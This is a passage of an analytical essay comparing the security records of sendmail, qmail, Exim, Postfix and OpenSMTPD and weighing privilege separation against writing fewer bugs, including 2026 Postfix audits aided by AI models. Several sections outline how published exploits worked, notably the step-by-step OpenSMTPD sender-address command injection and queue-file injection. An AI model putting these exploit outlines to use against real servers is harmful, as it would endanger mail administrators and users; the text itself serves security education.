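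In November, more than twenty-three years after Dowd's discovery in sendmail, the problem was header parsing again. CESNET's *Exim fixes 2 vulnerabilities* reports that a remote attacker could make Exim write past the end of a buffer while it decoded a message's header, in code running as root. The maintainers disclosed the flaw, later numbered CVE-2026-137702, on 25 November and released a second fix on 1 December because the first was incomplete. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Exim, допускающая удалённое выполнение кода* (2026), a Russian news report, traces the flaw to a buffer one byte shorter than the text it had to hold, and does not rule out an attacker running code as root. CESNET's severity score rates such an attack as difficult.

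### qmail and CVE-2005-1513

In March 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in the current version of qmail, such as a way for one user to take over another's account. He excluded denial of service, where an attacker stops a server from working without taking it over. He also excluded problems outside qmail, such as bugs in the operating system or in scripts that users run on their mail.

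Georgi Guninski published three flaws in qmail in May 2005 under the title *64 bit qmail fun*. One of them, CVE-2005-1513, is in the code that enlarges a buffer when the incoming text no longer fits. This code makes each new buffer an eighth larger than necessary and stores its size as a 32-bit number, which can't represent 4 GB or more. If a message contains a header line of nearly 4 GB, the new size should be about 4.5 GB, but the number restarts from zero at 4 GB and ends at about 512 MB. qmail then copies nearly 4 GB of text into the 512 MB buffer, overwriting whatever comes after it in memory.

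Bernstein denied that this was a security problem, and the flaw stayed in the code. On the page with qmail's guarantee, he wrote that "nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail-smtpd process". He was right about that process, because the scripts that start it limit its memory by default, to about 7 MB on Debian 10. In 2007 he wrote that nobody had found any security holes in qmail, and raised his offer to 1,000 dollars.

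Fifteen years after Guninski's report, Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) described a reliable attack on Debian's qmail package in its default configuration. Qualys had rediscovered the flaws during an audit and noticed that they also affected qmail-local, the program that delivers a message to a user. A remote sender can reach qmail-local by sending mail. The memory limit on qmail-smtpd didn't stop a huge message from reaching qmail-local, because qmail-smtpd passes a message on in pieces. Qualys checked many qmail packages, and all of them limited the memory of qmail-smtpd but not that of qmail-local.

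The attack needed 4 GB of disk space and 8 GB of memory on the server. Qualys overwrote memory to change which function qmail-local called later, so that qmail-local ran a command the sender had put in the recipient's address.

qmail-local runs under the recipient's user ID, so the attacker could choose whose account to take over by choosing the recipient. The exceptions were root and a few system users who don't own their home directories, which are the accounts that qmail-lspawn's checks exclude. Mail for root went to a separate account called alias. The attack therefore got everything that qmail-lspawn allows a delivery to have, and no more.

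Bernstein replied that his guarantee page had long mentioned that qmail assumes array lengths fit comfortably into 32 bits. He said he ran every qmail service with a memory limit, about 12 MB in his example, and recommended that others do the same. Qualys agreed that such a limit on all the services would prevent attacks through any of the three flaws. A maximum message size would also stop the remote attack, but not a local one, because only qmail-smtpd applies it.

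Whether this was a security hole in qmail depends on whether the memory limit counts as part of qmail. Taking over another user's account was Bernstein's example of what would win the reward, and the exclusions he listed in 2007 don't include memory limits. In his favour, he had said publicly that he assumed a memory limit, and one setting made the attack impossible. But his answer to Guninski was about qmail-smtpd, and packagers had protected that program but overlooked qmail-local. It seems right to count the flaw when comparing the servers' records, because administrators who installed a standard package were vulnerable to it.

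Debian's package also contained qmail-verify, another developer's addition that checks whether a recipient exists before qmail accepts the message. The original qmail lacks this check. qmail-verify should have rejected the address used in the attack, but it accepted the same address without its domain. It also ran as root and looked for files in users' home directories without first switching to each user's account. A local user could place a link in a home directory to find out whether any given file on the machine existed. Sendmail's handling of .forward files had posed a similar risk.

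### The 2026 audits of Postfix

According to CIRCL's *CVE-2011-1720 (GCVE-0-2011-1720)* (2011), a remote attacker could corrupt the memory of Postfix's SMTP server and possibly run code, if the administrator had enabled certain login methods. The code would have run in the server process, smtpd, under the postfix account.

In 2026 people used language models to search Postfix for defects much more thoroughly. On 3 May Venema announced a release that fixed a series of defects found by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and James (2026), in *Postfix stable release 3.11.2*, forwarded the announcement to a security mailing list. One defect was in proxymap, a process that looks up information for other parts of Postfix and that neither local nor remote users can reach. Another, from 1998, left files open after an error. James thought the most significant fix was for a bug that Kamil Frankowicz had reported.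 The bug dated from 2005 and could make a Postfix process read past the end of a buffer and stop.

Two bugs in smtp, the process that sends mail to other sites, followed in June. According to Postfix's description of the fixes, the bugs date from 2015 and 2020. The first could make smtp read memory it shouldn't, and either could crash it.

The largest batches came after that. For the July release, Postfix (2026) lists fifteen defects that Qualys found with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. For August, Postfix (2026) lists about as many, from Qualys and from OpenAI's security team. More than half in each batch were at least twenty years old. The September announcement, Postfix (2026), contains further findings from both groups. These are the defects that best show what an attacker could gain:

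| Release | Process and its job | Date of bug | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | postlogd, which writes Postfix's log | 2019 | A local user could possibly gain the postfix account, if two logging settings contradicted each other |
| July | postscreen, which screens connections before they reach smtpd | 2009 | A remote attacker could use up its memory |
| July | showq, which lists the queue and has no special privileges | 2015 | A local user could crash it |
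| July | cleanup, which writes messages to the queue | 2005 | A local user could make it read up to 11 bytes too far, without seeing them |
| July | local, which delivers mail and has access to root's powers | 1997 | Users could disrupt at most two deliveries of their own mail |
| August | smtpd, which receives mail from other sites | 2004 | A remote sender could get a second message past some rules and filters |
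| August | smtpd | 2018 | A remote attacker could use up its memory or crash one process |
| August | postdrop, which adds local users' mail to the queue with a group's permissions | 2002 | A local user could make the server reject mail for an address |
| September | smtpd, with an optional content filter | 2024 and 2025 | A remote sender could hide a second message inside the first (SMTP smuggling) |

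Most of these processes run as the postfix user and can't write to users' mailboxes. The bug in the one process with access to root privileges harmed only the user who triggered it. *Postfix stable release 3.11.6 and legacy releases* (James, 2026) describes the August defects as denial of service at most. This slightly understates them, since the flaw from 2004 let a message bypass rules the administrator had set.

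In July, Postfix's developers also fixed two bugs from 2006 that could corrupt memory while Postfix exchanged data with another service. One concerned LDAP, a kind of directory server in which companies keep addresses, and the other concerned external mail filters. To exploit either bug, an attacker first had to control the other service or the connection to it. However, several Postfix programs can use the LDAP code, including the local delivery program if the administrator keeps its aliases in a directory, so damage from the LDAP bug would not necessarily stay inside a process with few powers.

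The September release also adds a warning for administrators about a problem that OpenAI's team reported. If root creates a Postfix database file in a directory owned by a less privileged account, the directory's owner may be able to use this to gain further privileges. Venema chose a warning because a strict check would have broken existing installations. Dividing the server's background processes does little to reduce this risk, because it comes from commands that administrators run themselves.

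The next release, on 22 November, fixed twelve defects, including one that leaked information to local users and one that could disrupt the process that sends mail, according to *Postfix 3.11.8 Fixes Info Leak and SMTP Client DoS Flaws* (Touil, 2026). *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Postfix* (CERT-FR, 2026), an advisory from the French government's security team, also lists data exposure and remote denial of service as the risks.

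Venema wrote in July that he chose Postfix's architecture because he "knew that there were going to be mistakes", and that the error rate was still lower than the one he had designed for. Postfix now has about 150,000 lines of code, so it would contain around 150 bugs at his earlier rate of one per thousand lines. The audits have reported well under that number, although they can't have found every bug.

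### Other explanations for the difference

In these records, attackers repeatedly got root on the two single-program servers but not on the two divided ones. This is what we would expect if privilege separation limited the damage. But four servers are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. The sample also leaves out OpenSMTPD, a divided server in which a flaw published in 2020 gave remote attackers root.

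**Programming skill** could account for most of the contrast between qmail and sendmail. In 2007 Bernstein knew of four bugs in the qmail 1.0 releases, while sendmail's release notes reported hundreds for versions from the same years. A program with hardly any bugs has few security holes no matter how its author divides it, and Bernstein gives his low bug rate as the explanation. Skill explains less about Postfix, which had dozens of bugs, some of them for more than twenty years, yet nobody is known to have gained root through them.

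That is weaker evidence for separation than it looks, because many of the bugs were minor. A bug that read 11 bytes too far wouldn't have given an attacker root in sendmail either. The 2011 flaw is a better test. If an attacker had managed to run code through it, that code would have had the privileges of the postfix account. A similar bug in sendmail's receiving code would have given the attacker root in the default configuration.

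Code size explains only part of the difference. By Bernstein's count, sendmail 8.8.5 had 209,955 words of code in January 1997, and qmail 1.00 had 117,685 a month later. If security holes were proportional to code, qmail would have had about eight to sendmail's fourteen. Postfix has since grown to more than three times the 41,000 lines that Bernstein complained about in sendmail. Line-counting methods differ, but Postfix's milder record clearly doesn't come from being small.

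The effects of a server's features are harder to separate from those of its structure. qmail left out functions that many administrators wanted, and some installed additions such as qmail-verify. Comparing the original qmail with a complete sendmail therefore makes qmail look safer than many real installations were. In CVE-2019-10149, Exim's configuration language let an attacker run a command contained in an email address, and Exim's structure meant that the command ran as root. Running such a command would be a serious flaw even in a mail server without root's powers.

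Mail servers can't be compared by their number of known flaws, because they differ in popularity and scrutiny, and a short list may mean only that nobody has looked hard enough. Sendmail handled up to 75 percent of internet email in 2003, according to *Sendmail, Beware* (Naraine, 2003), so attackers and researchers had good reason to study it. More than a million servers ran qmail in 2007, yet its flaw CVE-2005-1513 was public for fifteen years before Qualys showed what an attacker could do with it. Postfix had bugs dating from 1997 that nobody reported until 2026.

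The worst known outcome of a bug also depends on how much effort people put into exploiting it. Schlittermann (2025), in *EXIM-Security-2025-12-09.1*, quotes someone who could corrupt Exim's memory remotely but couldn't turn this into a complete attack, and who thought further work might succeed. The reporter of a similar bug in Postfix might also stop before completing an attack. So "nobody has gained root through Postfix" describes the attacks people have published, and a better attack could make it false.

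The 2026 findings allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because researchers used AI tools on both Exim and Postfix that year. In Exim, they and others found one flaw that let strangers run code and another that corrupted memory in code running as root. In Postfix, the most powerful account that the announcements mention an attacker possibly gaining was the postfix account, and that required a local user and contradictory settings. An attacker who controlled an LDAP directory, or the connection to it, might have gained more access through the LDAP bug, but only on servers where the local delivery program uses the directory. The tools and the amount of work differed, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but a lack of scrutiny no longer explains Postfix's record very well.

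The most reliable comparison is between similar bugs in different processes. Sendmail in 2003, Exim in November 2026 and qmail in 2020 all mishandled a stranger's message header and wrote past the end of a buffer. In sendmail, the vulnerable process ran as root, and the attacker got root. In Exim, the vulnerable code also ran as root, although nobody has yet shown a complete attack. In qmail, the process ran as the recipient, and the attacker got the recipient's account. Better programmers might have avoided all three bugs, and a less popular server might have kept them hidden for longer, but neither would have changed which account the vulnerable process ran as.

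## Was it the separation that made qmail and Postfix safer?

Bernstein gave the parts of qmail separate accounts, but in his 2007 paper he wrote that this privilege minimisation "didn't help at all" and that qmail owed its security record to having few bugs. He also described a stricter kind of separation, which qmail lacked, that he thought would have helped.

### Bernstein's argument

Bernstein defines a bug as anything in a program that violates the user's requirements, and a security hole as anything that violates the user's security requirements, so every security hole is a bug. If programmers leave one bug in every N words of code, a computer with 10,000N words of code has about 10,000 bugs, and many of them are presumably security holes. Programmers can reduce the number of bugs by making fewer per word or by doing the same job with fewer words. They can also reduce the amount of trusted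 code, so that fewer of the remaining bugs can do harm.

Bernstein thinks qmail failed to reduce trusted code. Almost all of its code could affect users' files or their mail in transit, so a bug nearly anywhere could have been a security hole. He had reassured administrators in qmail's documentation that an intruder who controlled the qmaild, qmails and qmailr accounts and the mail queue still couldn't take over the system. By 2007 he regretted this emphasis, because an intruder who controlled only the qmailr account could steal and alter all outgoing mail.

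His remaining premise is that nobody had found a security hole in qmail. Separate accounts limit damage only after an attacker has exploited a bug, so if no attacker had done so, the accounts had not prevented any damage. That leaves few bugs and little code as the explanation for qmail's record. The reasoning is sound for the record up to 2007, if the premise is true. It doesn't show that the accounts were worthless, because they might still limit the damage from a bug exploited later.

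To compare the amount of code, Bernstein leaves out comments and counts each name, number or punctuation mark as one word:

| Period | qmail | Sendmail |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1996 | 74,745 (version 0.70) | 178,375 (version 8.7.5) |
| Early 1997 | 117,685 (version 1.00) | 209,955 (version 8.8.5) |
| Mid-1998 | 124,540 (version 1.03) | 232,188 (version 8.9.0) |

Bernstein doesn't think extra features explain why Sendmail has more code than qmail, since most of the code in both programs does the basic work of a mail server. Part of the difference comes from small coding choices. Sendmail repeats the same few lines in several places to move an open file from one descriptor number to another, whereas qmail has one short function for this and uses it a dozen times. qmail also stores each mailing list in a file with the list's name, so it can use the file system to look up a list. Sendmail keeps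 its lists in one file and needs code to parse it.

Still, the 1.0 versions of qmail were more than half the size of sendmail. Bernstein knew of four bugs in them, while sendmail's release notes listed hundreds. Even if "hundreds" means only two hundred, sendmail had fifty times as many known bugs in less than twice as much code. By his figures, qmail's low bug rate mattered far more than its small size.

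Separation helped prevent some bugs. An early bug made qmail put an old date on its failure notices. Bernstein had written the code for a program that sends a single message, then reused it in qmail-send, which sends many, and a variable kept the date of the previous notice. He wanted to make such hidden flows of data easier to see, and he credits qmail's separate processes with helping. They can't change each other's variables, and each keeps little state, which gives the programmer fewer chances to make mistakes. So he accepts that dividing qmail into processes made it safer, and denies only that restricting their privileges did.

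Venema found a similar benefit in Postfix. He says small programs are easier to maintain once the programmer has built a way for them to communicate. But Postfix's SMTP server alone had grown to almost 10,000 lines, half the size of the whole first test release.

### Why he rejected least privilege

Least privilege restricts a program to the powers it needs, but Bernstein objects that those powers are often enough to do serious harm. He grants that the rule may reduce the damage from some security holes, but says it almost never fixes them and distracts from work that would.

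Bernstein's example is a helper program in Netscape, an early web browser. The helper looked up names in DNS, the system that translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine. He says researchers had confined this helper so that it couldn't access the user's disk. In 2002 CERT/CC warned of buffer overflows in widely used DNS code, which an attacker could exploit by controlling the responses to a lookup. An attacker who took over Netscape's helper this way could change every later answer it gave and so redirect the user's web connections. This didn't require access to the disk, so the bug needed fixing just as much after the researchers confined the helper as before.

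The confinement method that Bernstein criticises comes from *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* by Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996). Their program, Janus, checks another program's requests to the operating system and blocks any that its rules don't allow. They tested it on document viewers such as Ghostscript, whose older versions let a malicious document read and write the user's files. Under Janus, a viewer could write only to its own directory and connect only to a protected part of the screen.

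The method works better for those viewers than for the DNS helper. A viewer that opens a single document holds nobody else's data, so an attacker who takes it over can do little except change how that document looks. The DNS helper looks up every site the user visits, so an attacker who takes it over with a single malicious response can falsify the answers for all the other sites.

### Making a bug harmless

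Bernstein proposes instead to arrange a program so that an attacker gains nothing by taking over part of it. His example is the sendmail code that extracts an address from a message's header, where Dowd found the 2003 flaw. An interpreter, a program that runs other code step by step, could check each step and allow this code only to read that one message and print one string. An attacker who exploited the flaw would then control only the printed address, which the sender of a message chooses anyway.

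He applies the same idea to jpegtopnm, a program that reads a compressed JPEG picture and writes it out as a bitmap, an uncompressed grid of pixels. Ordinary Unix functions are enough to confine it. Before the decoder starts, a process running as root does the following:

1. It sets the number of new files the decoder may open to zero, which also rules out network connections.
2. It makes an empty directory look like the entire file system.
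3. It picks a user ID for this one process, kills anything still running under that ID, and switches to it.
4. It forbids the decoder to start other processes.
5. It limits the decoder's memory.

The decoder can now only read the picture and write the bitmap. A malicious picture that takes over the decoder can produce any bitmap, but the sender could have displayed the same bitmap by sending an ordinary picture. Ariel Berkman rebuilt xloadimage, a Unix picture viewer, this way, as a series of filters that are easy to confine.

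Berkman had also found a buffer overflow in a library for playing movies, as homework for a course Bernstein taught in 2004. The students' work led Bernstein to publish 44 security holes, most of them in programs that people don't usually consider part of a computer's security.

Both examples assume that the user doesn't mind the sender controlling the output. This is easy to accept for pictures, and Bernstein had never heard of anyone wanting to protect parts of a JPEG from each other. It is less obvious for email, because a user who builds a message from several people's attachments may want to prevent each attachment from affecting the others or the header. The interpreter would then need stricter rules about which data can go where. Bernstein sees no reason why this shouldn't work for other requirements too, but he doesn't prove it. He also assumes that the operating system has no severe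 bugs and that the processor doesn't leak secrets between processes, and he calls the second assumption debatable.

When Schneier (2007) quoted the paper in *Thoughts on the Security of qmail*, a reader named Rennie raised another difficulty in the comments. Untrusted code can still do harm through anything it passes back to trusted code. The confinement therefore works only if the next program can safely handle every string that the address extractor might print. If the next program relies on the extractor to remove line breaks, for example, the extractor is trusted code again, because an attacker who controls it can leave them in.

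### Data from several senders

Many programs have to handle data from several senders at once. Maria's mail program, for example, lists the subjects of all her new messages. Each sender may choose the text of one entry but shouldn't be able to change the others. The operating system can't enforce this inside a single process. A bug in the code that handles the list could let a stranger's message change or hide a customer's entry, so all of this code has to be trusted.

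Bernstein advises merging data from different sources as late as possible. If the mail program builds the list of subjects first and then converts the character sets and shortens the long subjects, each of those steps handles everybody's data. If it processes each subject separately before building the list, it can confine each step as it would confine the picture decoder, and only the code that combines the finished entries has to be free of security bugs.

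He thinks the same change would help against cross-site scripting, in which text that one person submits to a website runs as a program in another visitor's browser. Websites combine text from many people into one page, and all the code that helps build the page has to keep that text from running as a program. If websites kept the pieces of text separate and the browser joined them at the last moment, only the joining code would have to do this.

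Some of Schneier's readers replied that confining a picture decoder is an application of least privilege. They were right about the mechanism, since in both cases the operating system blocks what a program doesn't need. But another reader, partdavid, explained that code with the least privilege can still violate the user's security requirements "a bit", while untrusted code can't violate them at all. To make the DNS helper untrusted, its programmers would have to confine it and also change how it works, so that a response about one site could not affect the answers about another.

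### The case for limiting damage

Bernstein's explanation of qmail's record is hard to turn into advice for programmers who make more mistakes than he did. Venema expected bugs in Postfix, so its developers didn't want its security to depend on a single mechanism. He makes the case in his slides under the motto "Plan for failure". A monolithic, privileged program has no internal barriers, so a single mistake can let a stranger run any command as root.

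Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, complains that Bernstein compares qmail only with sendmail and doesn't mention Postfix or Exim. The omission matters because Postfix is the harder case for Bernstein's explanation. It has had dozens of bugs, yet no remote attacker is known to have gained root through them. Bortzmeyer also doubts that an unclaimed reward proves much, since people may not have looked, and the software's author sets the rules and judges the entries. But he praises the idea that a bug in a parser doesn't have to be a security hole.

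Dividing a program also makes it more complex. fanf points out that the parts need a protocol to communicate, and that a modern mail server's protocol can't be as simple as Bernstein would like. For example, the part that receives mail has to query another part about whether an address exists while the sender is still connected. In 2006 fanf concluded that dividing the unprivileged part of a mail server further was probably not worth the complexity, and that only Bernstein thought a mail server should have more than one unprivileged account. A year later Bernstein wrote that using several accounts hadn't helped.

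### What OpenSSH gained from separation

Provos and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of privilege separation in OpenSSH. Before they divided the program, the process that handled a connection kept root privileges until the user logged out. In their version, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged process for each connection. Until the user has logged in, this process runs under an otherwise unused user ID and can access only an empty directory. It handles all network communication and has to go through the monitor for anything that requires privileges.

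The monitor accepts only certain requests at each stage. At first, the unprivileged process can request the numbers it needs to set up encryption and a signature that proves the server's identity. It can then have the monitor check whether a user name is valid, and after that whether a password or key is correct. If it makes a request that isn't allowed at that stage, the monitor ends the session. Once the user has logged in, the monitor starts a new process with that user's privileges.

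Provos and colleagues examined five flaws in earlier versions that could give an attacker root. Three didn't require a login: an integer overflow in code that processes network packets, a bug in the compression library zlib, and a flaw in one of the authentication methods. The other two, in the code for channels and for Kerberos tickets, required an account on the machine. In the divided version, none of the five would have given the attacker root. Some of the flaws were still unknown when the researchers wrote that version, so they can't have designed it around those. But they reached their conclusion by working out which process contains each bug, and they don't report trying the attacks.

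They also found that, including outside libraries, 17,589 lines of code (67.7 percent) run without special privileges and 8,391 (32.3 percent) run with them. For OpenSSH's own code, the split is about 75 to 25. If bugs are equally likely everywhere, about two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker extra privileges, and only a third of the code needs the most careful auditing. To separate the privileges, the researchers changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. Logging in took practically the same time as before.

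Two similar OpenSSH flaws from 2024 show what that division means in practice. In both, a timer could interrupt the program and call functions that aren't safe to run during an interruption. One flaw might have let an attacker run code as root, according to the release notes quoted in Praetorian's *OpenSSH sshd Signal-Handler Race (“regreSSHion”)*. The other, which Solar Designer (2024) disclosed a week later, was in the unprivileged process. Trend Micro considered it less worrying for that reason, and knew of no working attack. It was also less widespread, affecting only Red Hat's versions and other systems with Red Hat's patch, according to OpenSSH developer Damien Miller (2024).

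OpenSSH also comes closer than qmail to Bernstein's own standard. Provos and colleagues wanted an attacker who exploits a bug to be able to deny service only to himself. Each unprivileged process handles one connection, so it contains no other user's data. After login, an attacker who takes over the process gets the privileges of the account they logged in to, which they already have unless OpenSSH restricts that account to certain commands. Before login, an attacker could still use the process to connect to other machines on the local network, some of which might trust the server's address. The attacker could also look for bugs in the monitor by sending it malformed requests.

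### What the 2020 attack on qmail adds

The attack that Qualys published in 2020 supports part of each view. It did not give root access, because qmail delivers each message under the recipient's account. The separate accounts therefore did help, although Bernstein had written in 2007 that they hadn't. But the attack still exposed every ordinary user's mail, which fits Bernstein's point that least privilege can reduce the damage from a security hole without removing the need to fix it.

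The attack also weakens Bernstein's premise that none of qmail's bugs were security holes. In 2007 he said that the overflow Guninski had reported was the closest qmail had come to one, and that the same operation in another context could easily have been disastrous. When Guninski asked in 2020 whether Bernstein had paid the reward, Qualys replied that he hadn't, because he considered the flaw a vulnerability in the operating system's startup scripts.

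He thinks those scripts should have limited the memory of every qmail program. If he is right, qmail's safety depended on the operating system denying a process something it didn't need, in this case gigabytes of memory. Such a limit fits his own description of least privilege, and here it would have stopped the attack completely.

### Two aims of separation

Much of this disagreement is about what separation is for. Venema designed Postfix to limit damage, so that an attacker who takes over one part of the system doesn't control all of it. Bernstein came to think that separation counts as progress only if it makes taking over a part harmless, so that the attacker gets nothing they couldn't have got by sending ordinary input.

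| Part the attacker controls | What the attacker gains | Is the damage limited? | Is it harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendmail's address parser in 2003 | Root | No | No |
| qmail-local | The recipient's account | Yes | No |
| Netscape's confined DNS helper | Control over the user's web connections | Yes | No |
| OpenSSH's process before login | Access to the local network and to the monitor | Yes | Nearly |
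| The confined picture decoder | The choice of bitmap | Yes | Yes, if the sender may choose the picture |

Limiting damage is usually easier, because a programmer can often do it without changing what each part does. It also helps with bugs in code that has to handle many people's data, though administrators still have to fix those bugs quickly. Making a part harmless removes that urgency, but it requires handling each sender's data separately and making sure the next program can accept any output.

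The qmail bug could have been harmless if qmail had been divided differently. The buffer overflowed while qmail-local was reading a message's header to check whether the message was looping. qmail-local ran this check with the recipient's full permissions, although the check needs only the message and the recipient's address and returns only yes or no. If a confined process had done the check, an attacker who took it over could have made qmail bounce the message as looping, which any sender can do by adding the right header line. The attacker could also have hidden a real loop, which would waste the server's time but wouldn't expose anyone's mail.

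## How have divided mail servers still been taken over?

OpenBSD is a Unix-like operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, and its mail server, OpenSMTPD, is divided much like Postfix. The process that handles outside connections runs under an unprivileged account called _smtpd and can see only an empty directory instead of the file system. A parent process keeps root's powers but, according to Chehade's *OpenSMTPD advisory dissected*, has only three jobs: opening users' .forward files, checking passwords and starting the programs that deliver mail. Even so, Qualys showed in January 2020 that a stranger could run commands as root on an OpenSMTPD server by sending it an email.

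Gilles Chehade, OpenSMTPD's original developer, heard that Qualys had found something before he heard what it was. He spent a few hours rereading the privileged code, where a bug would do the most harm, and found nothing because the bug was in the unprivileged process.

### How an address became a command

Qualys' *LPE and RCE in OpenSMTPD (CVE-2020-7247)* (2020) traces the flaw to the code that checks addresses. An email address has a local part before the @ sign and a domain after it. OpenSMTPD allows only certain characters in the local part. Some of these have a special meaning to a shell, so OpenSMTPD replaces them with colons before it delivers the message. The attack gets past both defences:

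1. The attacker connects and gives a sender address that has no domain and has forbidden characters in its local part.
2. The unprivileged process checks the address, and the local part fails. Before rejecting an address, however, the code looks for two exceptions. One is the empty address that mail servers use for failure notices. The other is an address without a domain, which some mail programs send when they run on the same machine. The attacker's address fits this exception, so the code adds the server's own domain and accepts the address without going back to the invalid local part.
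3. OpenSMTPD's processes pass the address along in well-formed internal messages, like any other sender address.
4. To deliver the message, OpenSMTPD puts together a command line with the name of the delivery program, the sender's address and the recipient's user name.
5. The parent starts a new process, which gives this line to a shell. The shell looks for characters that separate one command from the next, finds one inside the address, and runs part of the address as a command. With the default type of mailbox, the process still has root's powers at this point.

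The two defences failed together because the code that inserts colons relied on the address check. That code covers only the special characters that the check allows, since the check should already have rejected the rest.

The attacker's command had to be short, because a local part should have at most 64 characters. Qualys got around this limit with an idea from the Morris worm. The short command made the shell run the body of the message, which the delivery program receives as its input.

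This attack worked without corrupting memory or taking over the unprivileged process. OpenSMTPD has several protections against misbehaving code, but here every process did what its programmers had written it to do. By default, OpenSMTPD accepts mail only from the machine it runs on, so only people with access to that machine could attack it. If the administrator had set it up to receive mail from the internet, anyone could.

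### Why the bug was harmless until 2018

Chehade introduced the bug in October 2014, when he changed the address check to accept addresses without a domain. OpenSMTPD had rejected them until then, so some mail programs didn't work with it.

At that time a bad address could do no damage. OpenSMTPD had built-in code for each delivery method, and for the default mailboxes it started the delivery program directly, without a shell. But this code had many special cases, and some of it ran in the privileged process, which Chehade wanted to keep as simple as possible. In May 2018 OpenSMTPD's developers moved each delivery method into a separate program and started all of them the same way.

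These programs expect their options on a command line, where quotation marks can group several words into one option. Chehade used the standard shell to parse such lines, as other mail servers do, because code he wrote himself might have had bugs. He assumed the address check had already removed anything dangerous.

There were good reasons for both changes, and the one in 2018 reduced the amount of privileged code. A programmer working on delivery in 2018 would have had to reread an exception in the receiving code from 2014 to notice the danger.

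The shell let a stranger run a command, but the command ran as root because of an old mailbox format called mbox, which keeps all of a user's mail in one file. All users' mailboxes are in a shared directory that belongs to root, so Maria's account could write to her mailbox but couldn't create it. Programs also have to lock the mailbox so that two of them don't change it at once, traditionally by creating another file in the same directory. The program that handles all this, mail.local, is older than OpenSMTPD and was written to start as root and then give up its privileges itself.

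OpenSMTPD never ran a delivery program as root, except to deliver to an mbox file. Its developers couldn't easily drop this exception, because a newly installed OpenBSD machine may have no ordinary users, and the system emails its security reports to root. The attacker's command ran in the short time after the privileged process started and before mail.local would have given up root.

Without this exception, an attacker could do less, as the other delivery methods show. Servers that used Maildir, a newer format that stores each message as a separate file in the user's own directory, were not affected. On servers that handed their mail to another program through a protocol called LMTP, an attacker could run commands, but not as root.

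### Chehade's diagnosis

One extra test in the address check would have fixed the bug. Chehade rewrote the function instead, so that it handles each exception separately, but he didn't think this was enough either. He called the flaw "a correct implementation of an incorrect logic". In his view a safer programming language would not have prevented it, and neither would further checks, because a programmer who misunderstands what to check will repeat the mistake in the next check. He wanted safeguards that would limit the damage even if OpenSMTPD let completely untrusted text through, and he proposed four changes:

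- **Start delivery programs without a shell.** This would have stopped the attack, although the privileged process would remain. Commands in users' .forward files still need a shell, so a small separate program would run those, without root's powers.
- **Refuse to deliver mail to root.** Administrators would have to name another user to receive root's mail, as those with Maildir already did.
- **Let mail.local run without root's powers**, for example by changing the permissions of the shared mail directory.
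- **Create and lock the mailbox in OpenSMTPD itself**, then start mail.local as the recipient.

Chehade had never liked delivering mail to root. He writes that people got angry whenever he suggested that OpenSMTPD should behave differently from other mail servers.

His proposals took years to carry out. According to the release notes for OpenSMTPD 6.7.0p1, mail.local can run as an ordinary user, with a separate program to lock the mailbox. OpenBSD's change log shows that in February 2024, four years after the attack, Chehade stopped the server from running custom commands set by root. On the same day, another developer, Todd Miller, made LMTP deliveries run as the recipient instead of _smtpd.

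### How a reply became delivery instructions

Qualys published a second flaw in February 2020, less than a month after the first. *LPE and RCE in OpenSMTPD's default install (CVE-2020-8794)* (2020) describes a bug in the part of OpenSMTPD that sends mail to other sites. The untrusted input is the other server's reply.

An SMTP server answers each command with a three-digit code, usually followed by text for people to read. If the last line of a multi-line answer contained only the code, OpenSMTPD read past the end of that line and copied what came next in memory, which was more text from the same server. An attacker who controlled the server could therefore choose the copied text and, unlike in a normal reply line, include line breaks in it.

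OpenSMTPD saved the text of an error in the queue file that describes the message, where each line is a separate field. Other fields determine whether the message goes to another site or to a local user, which command delivers it, and which account runs that command. Because the attacker's error text contained line breaks, OpenSMTPD later read parts of it as new fields. These fields made it deliver the failure notice on its own machine by running a command of the attacker's choice as root.

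The attack worked in the default configuration, because a machine that accepts no mail from outside may still send some. The attacker had to control the receiving server or intercept the connection to it.

To attack a server that accepts mail, Qualys sent it a message that would produce a failure notice, then waited for OpenSMTPD to connect to Qualys' own server and deliver the notice. This attack was harder because OpenSMTPD still had the notice in memory as outgoing mail and would not reread the altered file until it restarted. Qualys could crash OpenSMTPD but then had to wait for an administrator, an update or a reboot to start it again.

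The bug dated from December 2015. Before the 2018 redesign, an attacker could use it to run commands as any user except root, and afterwards as root too. Qualys also tested the attack against version 6.6.3p1, which already contained some of OpenSMTPD's recent changes. The attack still gave root access on machines with mbox files, and access to any ordinary user's account on others.

### Unangst on mixing data and trusting the child

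Ted Unangst, an OpenBSD developer, reviewed both flaws in *rethinking openbsd security* (2020), a post on his blog flak. He thinks the most serious problem in the second case was that OpenSMTPD kept its own delivery instructions in the same file as the remote server's untrusted reply. If OpenSMTPD had saved the reply in a separate file, he writes, the reading error would have been "mostly harmless". He suspects nobody had recognised the danger of mixing data from different trust levels.

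In September 2026 Venema announced a fix for a Postfix bug from 2005 that had the same trigger. When a remote server sent a three-digit code and no other text, Postfix's sending process could process old data left in memory. Qualys found this bug too, and Venema listed it under "Other bugs", separately from the security problems. The two bugs are not identical, but Postfix's design also makes this kind of mistake less dangerous, because its queue files can't contain a command to run.

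Demi Obenour makes this argument in a message thanking Venema for Postfix. Obenour adds that Postfix normally delivers mail without a shell. When it does use one, it replaces special characters in the sender's details with underscores. Obenour concludes that neither attack on OpenSMTPD would work on Postfix, even if the attacker already controlled one of its unprivileged processes.

Postfix has not completely avoided the problem. OpenAI's security team found that line breaks in a message's envelope could end up in local mailbox files. The September release therefore doesn't allow line breaks in the envelope when a message enters through postdrop, the program that queues local users' mail.

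Unangst also criticizes the parent process. OpenSMTPD's developers had separated the processes to guard against an attacker who corrupts the memory of the network-facing one. But the parent runs as root and "will execute the commands and arguments that it receives" from the others. Unangst was alarmed by how easily a child process could control the parent. He writes that all the parts of a system can look secure while the connections between them are weak.

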